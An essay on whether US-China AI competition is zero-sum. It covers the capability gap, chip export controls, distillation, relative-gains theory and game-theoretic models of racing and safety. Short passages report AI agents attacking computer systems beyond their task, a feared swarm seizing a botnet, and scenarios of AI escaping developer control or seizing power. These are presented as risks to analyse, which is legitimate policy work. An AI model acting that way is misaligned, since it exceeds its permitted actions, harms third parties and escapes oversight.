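# Is AI competition between great powers zero-sum, and does research cooperation make it more stable?

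## The rivalry and the terms used to judge it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 both governments have treated leadership in it as a matter of national power. Much of the official language describes a race, which implies that the contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. If that is right, the two governments have little to talk about, and joint research that helps one country harms the other. But some agreements would leave both countries better off if the contest is not zero-sum, or is zero-sum only in places.

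### Who competes, and for what

Three American companies build the strongest models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). China has no fixed leading group. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of capable developers. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Companies compete from day to day, while governments decide what they may buy and sell. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese government presses its own labs to use domestic ones.

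Everyone else is some way behind. The European Union said in April 2025 that it aimed to become a global leader in AI, and the French company Mistral trains its own models, but no European developer has matched the American leaders. Britain has part of Google DeepMind and a government institute that tests frontier models. Russia matters mainly as a nuclear power and a user of other people's technology. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a think-tank paper from Donald Trump's first term, cites the analyst Alina Polyakova's warning that cheap commercial AI could make Russian disinformation far more adaptable.

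The United States and China are competing for wealth, military advantage, export markets, the power to set technical standards, and influence over how other governments use AI on their own citizens. Brookings quotes a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70 percent of it going to the two countries. Their goals differ somewhat, though. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, notes that Beijing has explicitly emphasized AI in manufacturing. Some Chinese researchers also believe that joining models to robots is a better path to general intelligence than the American focus on the models themselves.

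### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at six to nine months, the range Wang gives. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

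For a few months in the middle of the year, the American lead seemed to be disappearing. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios titled its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In September, the China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

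By December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth place on an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that it scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 each for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Part of the drop is due to a late October revision of the index, which added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version.

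These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Every model scores near the maximum on easy tests, so an average over such tests shows a small gap however large the real one is. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of high-school competition mathematics, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, whose questions no developer could have trained on, it scored 41.7 percent against 78. Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in British and American government tests, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The harder tests seem the better guide to questions of war and safety, which depend on what a system can do at its limit. Judged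 by those tests, the United States ends 2026 with a clear lead, though still one of months.

Whether it will last is harder to say. Wang puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai together. China has the advantage in electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. 祁 suspects that American labs are starting to use their lead to advance faster, by developing new models with their best existing ones, but adds that the evidence does not yet establish this.

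The two countries' progress is also linked. Some Chinese developers have drawn on American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to four Chinese firms. These are Anthropic's own allegations, and nobody has measured how much the practice helped, but it still matters for policy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. The gap in months doesn't show how large the derived part is, but if it is large, China would slow down too, at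 least for a while.

### Zero-sum, mixed, stable

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so that no outcome is better for both. Two governments bidding for a single factory's yearly output of chips are in that position, because every chip that goes to one is a chip the other cannot have. (The next section gives the formal test.)

In a mixed-motive contest, the sides have some conflicting interests and some shared ones. For example, two rival navies in the same strait each want to control it, but both want to avoid a collision.

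Strategic stability means that no major power sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to arm. The Cold War superpowers came closer to it once both had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, because a first strike would then have led to the attacker's own destruction.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a country builds a missile shield to protect its cities, and its neighbor, fearing an attack from behind the shield, builds more missiles. This can happen even if neither wants war. Brookings judged that the United States and China were already in an acute security dilemma, and that AI in weapons could deepen it by pushing each country to nationalize its research and hide more of what it was doing.

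Whether a contest is zero-sum and whether it is stable are separate questions. Two companies competing for a fixed market are in a zero-sum contest with no danger of war. Two states that both want to avoid war can still enter one unintentionally. Evidence that the United States and China share some interests therefore does not show that their rivalry is stable.

"Cooperation" also covers two different activities. In coordination, the parties pursue agreed aims separately. For example, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, a principle each country can follow without showing the other anything. In collaboration, the parties work together. *The AI Superpower Rivalry*, a March 2025 article in The Diplomat, cites a Georgetown University database with 47,715 AI papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote together.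 The next most frequent partner, Britain, had 18,400. Collaboration is meant to help people learn from each other, but that learning is also the main worry about it.

### How AI became a race

Accounts of the AI rivalry between the United States and China usually start in March 2016, when a Google program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of Go, before an audience of more than 280 million, most of them Chinese. In July 2017 China published its New Generation AI Development Plan, in which it aimed to catch up by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become a global leader by 2030. Brookings observed that Americans were not used to another country announcing plans to displace them. The Trump administration responded with tighter screening of Chinese investment, closer scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs, and more prosecutions for economic espionage. By early 2019 Michael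 Kratsios, a White House technology official, was writing about an AI "arms race" in the press.

Objections to the phrase "arms race" came almost at once. In Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, from March 2019, the cybersecurity researcher Justin Sherman gave two reasons for dropping it. First, AI development in the two countries was interconnected. Chinese companies had put billions of dollars into American AI firms, American companies depended on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers wrote papers together. Second, many uses of AI benefit both populations, as better prediction of cancer would. Sherman still called for sanctions on Chinese entities that steal American intellectual property. He objected to "arms race" thinking partly because it led to export controls so broad that they would hurt American universities and businesses.

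Unlike a missile, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, as electricity is, so a country can get better at it without arming itself. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole for this reason. Many prefer "technology race". Scholars also agree that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

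That concession has become more important since 2019. One can distinguish a missile program from the rest of the economy, but a general AI model is harder to divide this way. Kimi K3 can build attractive websites, and it also completed the entire simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The critics are right that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but that doesn't mean anyone can separate the part that is from the rest.

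The objection did not prevail in Washington. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued rules to limit China's access to advanced chips, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and cloud computing. Days later the new Trump administration issued an order on American leadership in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes what followed. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In March OpenAI, advising the government on its forthcoming AI plan, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", the same date as in Beijing's own 2017 plan. In May the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that America would lose the race without the ban, but the measure did not become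 law.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, published the first results that September. They covered politics as well as performance, and NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. By 2026 CAISI's reports routinely included a chart of American and Chinese capability over time, an official measure of the race. Meanwhile, diplomacy continued, from a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025 to the summits of 2026.

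### Three positions

People who hold that the contest must be won include Vance, OpenAI in its 2025 submission, and SCSP, whose report on distillation is about how to "protect the lead". Wang agrees, though with a different emphasis. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but changed that view as the gap in computing power widened, and still worries about American morale. In a Stanford survey, 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. China's 2017 plan expresses the same ambition for China. People can take this position without believing that AI is zero-sum throughout, if they think the harm of coming second would outweigh all the shared benefits. Vance gave a reason to think so in Paris when he warned that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and their surveillance.

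Others see a mixed contest that needs rules. Brookings accepted that the United States should guard its most important technologies, and borrowed the phrase "small yard, high fence" for protecting a few of them very well. Outside those few technologies, it wanted agreed limits on AI in warfighting, regular talks between senior officials, and shared work in fields such as health care. The fullest Chinese statement of this view is Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sun wants the two countries to think of themselves less as "technological competitors" and more as "co-risk bearers", because neither can deal alone with terrorists who use AI, AI-related biological threats, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

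Sun's proposals are modest. Sun leaves substantive military cooperation for later, since trust is low and compliance is hard to check, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun also denies wanting a "G2" in which two powers run the world's AI. Chinese official statements, much like American ones, include both competitive and cooperative aims. Beijing has kept its goal of global leadership, but after Busan both governments said they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI.

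Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that racing is self-defeating. Abiri disputes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the article's term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. This belief assumes that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, citing against the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

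Later figures complicate that point. On Epoch's index, as SCSP reads it, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 five points above Kimi K3. Leads in AI have been short, but they have not simply disappeared, so a government that hopes to renew its lead every few months is not obviously mistaken. Abiri's argument rests more on the third claim. If dropping its safeguards exposes a country to cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and systems it cannot control, it has reason to keep them whether or not its rival does the same. One country could therefore begin Abiri's program alone, whereas Sun's needs a partner in Washington.

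## Which parts of AI competition are zero-sum

When a government weighs a deal with its rival, it considers its own gain and often also relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with the rival. It will accept almost any deal that benefits it if it cares only about its own gain, but it has nothing to negotiate with its rival if it cares only about relative gains. Simple algebra shows where that second extreme lies.

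### The test

Let G₁ and G₂ be what two states gain from an outcome, compared with having no deal, and let k be the weight each puts on the other's gain. The first state values the outcome at U₁ = G₁ − k·G₂, and the second at U₂ = G₂ − k·G₁. With k = 0 a state looks only at its own gain, and with k = 1 it looks only at the difference between the two. Adding the two values gives

U₁ + U₂ = (1 − k)(G₁ + G₂)

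The contest is zero-sum if this total is zero for every possible outcome. As long as the two states can gain more or less between them depending on what they do, that requires k = 1. (The exception is a prize of fixed size, such as one factory's yearly output of chips. There G₁ + G₂ never changes, so the contest is zero-sum however the two governments feel about each other.)

Suppose a deal gives country A 4 units and country B 2, and each country subtracts k times the other's gain from its own. B values the deal at 2 − 4k, so if k is above 0.5, B refuses it because A would gain more, even though B would gain too. If A gives B one unit, each country gets 3 and values the deal at 3(1 − k), so both accept for any k below 1. In general, both sides accept when k is lower than the smaller gain divided by the larger. A government that worries about relative gains is therefore mostly demanding an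 even split, and its worry prevents a deal only when the gains are lopsided and neither side can transfer some of its gain to the other.

If k is exactly 1, a government cares only about relative gains and is indifferent between peace and a disaster that ruins both countries equally. Suppose a war, or an AI system that nobody can stop, causes each country a loss of L. Each then values the disaster at −L + kL, which is zero when k = 1. A state that values its survival would not be indifferent to ruin, so its k cannot be 1 for every outcome, though it can be close to 1 when the stakes are smaller.

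### When relative gains block a deal

The political scientist Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) made relative gains central to a long debate. Grieco argued that states have no world government to protect them, so each must worry that a partner will later become an enemy and use its gains against it. Grieco's formula was U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff and W its partner's. Dividing by 1 + k gives the formula above with a weight of k/(1 + k). This weight approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it, so even on Grieco's account, a contest over a prize that can grow is never strictly zero-sum.

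Grieco also expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, higher in security than in trade, and higher when a state can easily turn the gains into power. These conditions suggest a high k for the United States and China over frontier AI.

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that strong relative-gains concerns can turn many two-state games into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But the effect fades quickly as more states join. Suppose ten equal countries each compare themselves with the average of the other nine. A deal that gives two of them 1 unit each raises the average each partner compares itself with by only a ninth of a unit, so both want the deal even at k = 1. A country that refuses such deals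 falls behind those that accept them. This result is less reassuring for frontier AI, where only two countries are close to the front, than for chip trade or standard setting, where Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia also matter.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains the concern about relative gains with a model in which each state wants only its own gains, but a state that gains more today may be able to attack tomorrow. If a state could gain more from war than it would lose by fighting, unequal gains are dangerous and cooperation breaks down. States can live with an uneven deal when war would be too destructive to be worth fighting. In the terms used here, k depends on the technology of war. Nuclear weapons should have lowered k between great powers, and AI would raise it again if it made force usable.

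### Weapons, markets and standards

Military advantage comes nearest to k = 1. The value of a drone fleet depends mainly on how it compares with the fleet it may have to fight, so if both countries double their fleets, they spend more money without becoming safer. But this means both could gain from agreeing not to expand their fleets.

Market share is zero-sum because shares always add up to 100 percent, but revenue is not, because the market can grow. If a country's companies go from 60 percent of a $100 billion market to 50 percent of a $200 billion market, they lose share but earn $40 billion more a year. Share matters in itself mainly when it gives a country leverage, for example if foreign governments come to depend on its models.

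Technical standards are partly zero-sum in another way. Companies in both countries sell more when their products work together, so almost any common standard is better than none, but each country wants it to use its own patents. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner found the same pattern in disputes over radio frequencies and telecommunications. States agreed that they needed rules but disagreed about which ones, and the more powerful states usually got their way.

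### Advanced chips

In the short run, competition for advanced chips is close to zero-sum because the factories that make them take years to build, so supply is nearly fixed. Over a decade the supply grows, and a sale can then benefit both sides, since the seller earns money and the buyer gets computing power. A government that blocks the sale gives up its own country's gain to reduce its rival's. If an export control makes American sellers lose 1 unit and Chinese buyers lose 3, it makes sense only if the US government values a unit of Chinese loss at more than a third of a unit of American gain.

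The US government has changed its policy several times on which chips to restrict. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, has been widening its controls since October 2022, though *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the progress as "in fits and starts". The Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but it never came into use because the Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules on Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, so that officials would review sales to China case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. At the end of May, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they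 still needed licenses to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them from data centers in other countries. The rule BIS announced on November 16, 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", about what 760 H200 chips supply. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work across sites.

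The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. At the same time, BIS repealed most of the unused Biden system, including its export category for model weights.

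Many restricted chips reached China before November despite the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there, which would be on the order of a million chips. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia and may have diverted chips to China. President Trump suggests in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

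Critics argue that US chip controls have pushed China to build its own industry. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites the growing maturity of Chinese chipmaking equipment and Huawei's plans for commercial production at 7 nanometers, which is still several generations behind the leading factories in Taiwan. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who concede that tighter rules would partly restrict access to advanced computing, but expect demand for cheap AI services to speed the move to domestic chips.

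*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, in scenarios for two US policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent from the big American cloud providers. The stricter one closes off renting and smuggling and withdraws the export licenses for H200 chips.

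| US capacity as a multiple of China's in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

The strongest version of the critics' argument assumes that Chinese production will grow fast only if strict controls force it to. On that assumption, the United States ends the decade with a fivefold advantage under either policy. Strict controls would not increase its advantage in 2030, and it would lose sales and influence over Chinese customers, but its lead would be much larger in the meantime. Rhodium Group estimates a twelvefold advantage in 2027 under strict controls, against six- or sevenfold otherwise. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the next few years matter more than the ones after. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

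### Training on a rival's answers

Chinese developers can also benefit from American computing power without using American chips, by distilling American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies share premium subscriptions among teams and use a gray market of intermediaries to hide where their requests come from.

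The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and American developers use it on their own models. They object to the scale of the Chinese companies' distillation, the evasion of blocks and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. They also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models, partly to make up for a lack of chips. Reuters noted that this could undercut the chip controls if it works.

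Distillation differs from chip smuggling in that the American company still has its model afterward. It loses some sales and part of the lead that its spending bought. The Chinese company gains, and so do customers anywhere who want a cheap model. Over a single year, the two countries' gains and losses may well add up to more than zero. Over a longer period they may not, if American companies invest less in new models because rivals can copy them cheaply. Governments grant patents to keep copying from discouraging investment in this way.

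It is still unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Chinese models fell further behind after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on it in the autumn, as they would if it mattered a great deal. But American labs were speeding up in the same months, and part of the apparent drop came from a change in how one index scored the models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* also reported in December that many Chinese developers had turned to Google's models. Their quick switch suggests that they find distillation very useful, but it doesn't show how many months it saves them.

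### Knowledge, medicine and protection

Scientific knowledge does not run out when a second country uses it. A training method that engineers in Hangzhou publish works just as well in California. Governments worry about other countries using it only because some knowledge is easy to turn into power, so k should be higher for a better way to guide missiles than for a result in astronomy.

Medicine is among the least zero-sum parts of AI competition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that AI could help cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). A cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would also cure patients in Ohio. The two countries would still compete over patents and over who makes the drug, but on Powell's reasoning k should be low, because a cure can't be used to invade a country. At k = 0.2, both sides would still favor a deal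 that gave one of them four times as much as the other.

Protection from accidents and misuse is also a shared interest, in this case because the damage crosses borders. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a botnet would hit both countries wherever the swarm came from.

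Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies will find it profitable to deploy AI agents whose work nobody has checked, because they keep the profits while everyone shares the risk. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The paper proposes treating the tools for checking AI as public goods, which markets undersupply. The same logic applies between countries. A Chinese lab that checks its agents carefully protects Americans who pay nothing for it, so each government has some reason to want the other's labs to be good at safety. That doesn't settle how much each government will spend on safety while racing.

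### A discovery that a government can keep or publish

The same piece of knowledge can be a relative gain or a shared one, depending on who has it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that one of its internal Claude models had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards. But the panel expects the attack to improve and advises organizations to keep moving to quantum-resistant codes.

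Because Anthropic published its findings, engineers in Beijing and Washington learned at the same time which systems to trust and which to watch. If one government had instead found an attack that did break a widely used code, and had kept it secret, it could have read its rival's messages and gained intelligence at its rival's expense.

But a government that keeps such a discovery secret may leave its own banks and ministries exposed, because they probably use the same code, and replacing it everywhere might alert the rival. The advantage also ends when the rival makes the same discovery, which may not take long if its AI is only six to nine months behind. A short lead therefore makes publication more attractive, since the government gives up only a few months of spying and warns everyone it wants to protect.

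Governments can also warn of a weakness without publishing the details. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to new codes because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). Such a warning lets everyone, including rivals, start switching without revealing how to attack the old codes.

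### If the winner takes everything

The best argument for treating AI as zero-sum is that a single win could end the contest. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. On this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, could do most or all jobs, including research. Large numbers of AGI systems doing research together would speed up science and economic growth, and the country that had them would soon be far ahead in military technology as well. It would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals.

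The winner's political values would prevail too. The usual fear is that an authoritarian winner would abolish free elections wherever it could and make its control over people permanent. On this view k hardly matters, because only one country can control the world and the contest is therefore zero-sum even between governments that wish each other no harm.

The argument has become stronger in 2026 because AI has begun to speed up its own development, which Amodei dates to about the summer. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A lead that was of little military use in 2024 might therefore be decisive later.

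Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, that the critical period will probably fall within those years, and that he sees no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during it. The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily they can be repaired. If the powers put off a joint research program for five years, its benefits come five years late, but a country that loses its independence to a rival with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may never get it back.

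### The reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself and will probably win. They start from the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign and then lower two of them. Each pair in the table lists one country's payoff first and the other's second.

| | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks of racing | After doubting a decisive advantage |
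|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The supporters' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. An AI system might seize power, or a small group might use one to do so. A losing state might start a preventive war. Societies might break down under repeated disruptions, or gradually hand over control to AI because competition rewards it. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. Making AI follow its developers' intentions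 would remove only the danger of an AI system seizing power.

They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because coming first may not bring a decisive advantage. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. War also takes large numbers of weapons, and robotics has moved more slowly than software. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks how a marginal lead in models would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and logistics also matter. A rival falling behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers. Most experts put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five would stop the best-equipped states.

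AI might speed up its own development and quickly create a large gap between competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage also requires someone to stay in control of the AI, which becomes less likely the faster it develops.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. Chip smuggling and distillation both show how hard it is to keep one country's advances from reaching its rivals. The two authors also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. American policy has hardened since then. But according to Rhodium Group, Beijing has been trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry, which would be odd if its overriding goal were to reach AGI first.

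The payoffs in the table's last column are weaker than the argument around them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that with these payoffs racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and strictly speaking that is true, because a country whose rival holds back gets 3 either way. But if the rival races, racing still pays 1 and holding back pays 0. A government that sees any chance at all of its rival racing should therefore race. To avoid this, the authors argue that the chance is not fixed, because racing provokes the rival and restraint can reassure it. On their numbers, if racing makes the rival certain to race, holding back is better as long as it brings that chance below two thirds. (They ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs more than on the exact values.)

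The payoffs in that column also leave out relative gains. Applying the formula to those payoffs with k = 0.5 makes racing alone worth 3, mutual restraint 1.5, mutual racing 0.5, and holding back while the other races −1.5. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, as it is for any k between 0 and 1.

A good reply is that a payoff of 3 is too high for a country that races alone. The reduction from 4 accounts only for the chance that the country fails to dominate, but by rushing it could also lose control of its own AI. At k = 0.5, that risk would have to lower the payoff from 3 to below 1.5 before a government that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too.

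## How racing changes the effort spent on safety

Testing an AI system and building safeguards into it take time and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to make the system more capable. Some researchers call this the "alignment tax", and a developer in a close race has a reason to put less time and computing power into safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time to learn how to control superintelligence and would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety rivals would give up, and what would make them stop giving it up.

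### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

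A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose total safety, a level of 1, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader would respond by cutting a little too, and the cuts would continue until the laggard had no safety left to cut. The leader would then win with a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, the cuts would stop when the leader's safety reached 0.6, because the laggard would then be no better off winning with low safety than losing to a safer leader. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by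 the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by dropping precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
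| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but not if it is strong, because a strong team expects to win anyway. A reckless team therefore wins only if its rivals are weak too. When everyone knows every team's capability, a disaster only requires the two best teams to be close in capability, which can happen whether they are strong or weak.

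### When it helps to know how the rival is doing

In that model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A state that is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·d)), where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. As m grows, the probability of winning with any given lead approaches 1.

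Disaster usually becomes more likely as m rises, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In the strong-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, an open race was safer than a secret one when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6.

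The United States and China already know roughly how their AI models compare, since outsiders can test most of the models they release and CAISI publishes a chart of the gap. This openness should make the race safer if a lead of a few months has little effect on who wins. It would make the race more dangerous if such a lead came to decide the winner, which could happen as AI speeds up its own development.

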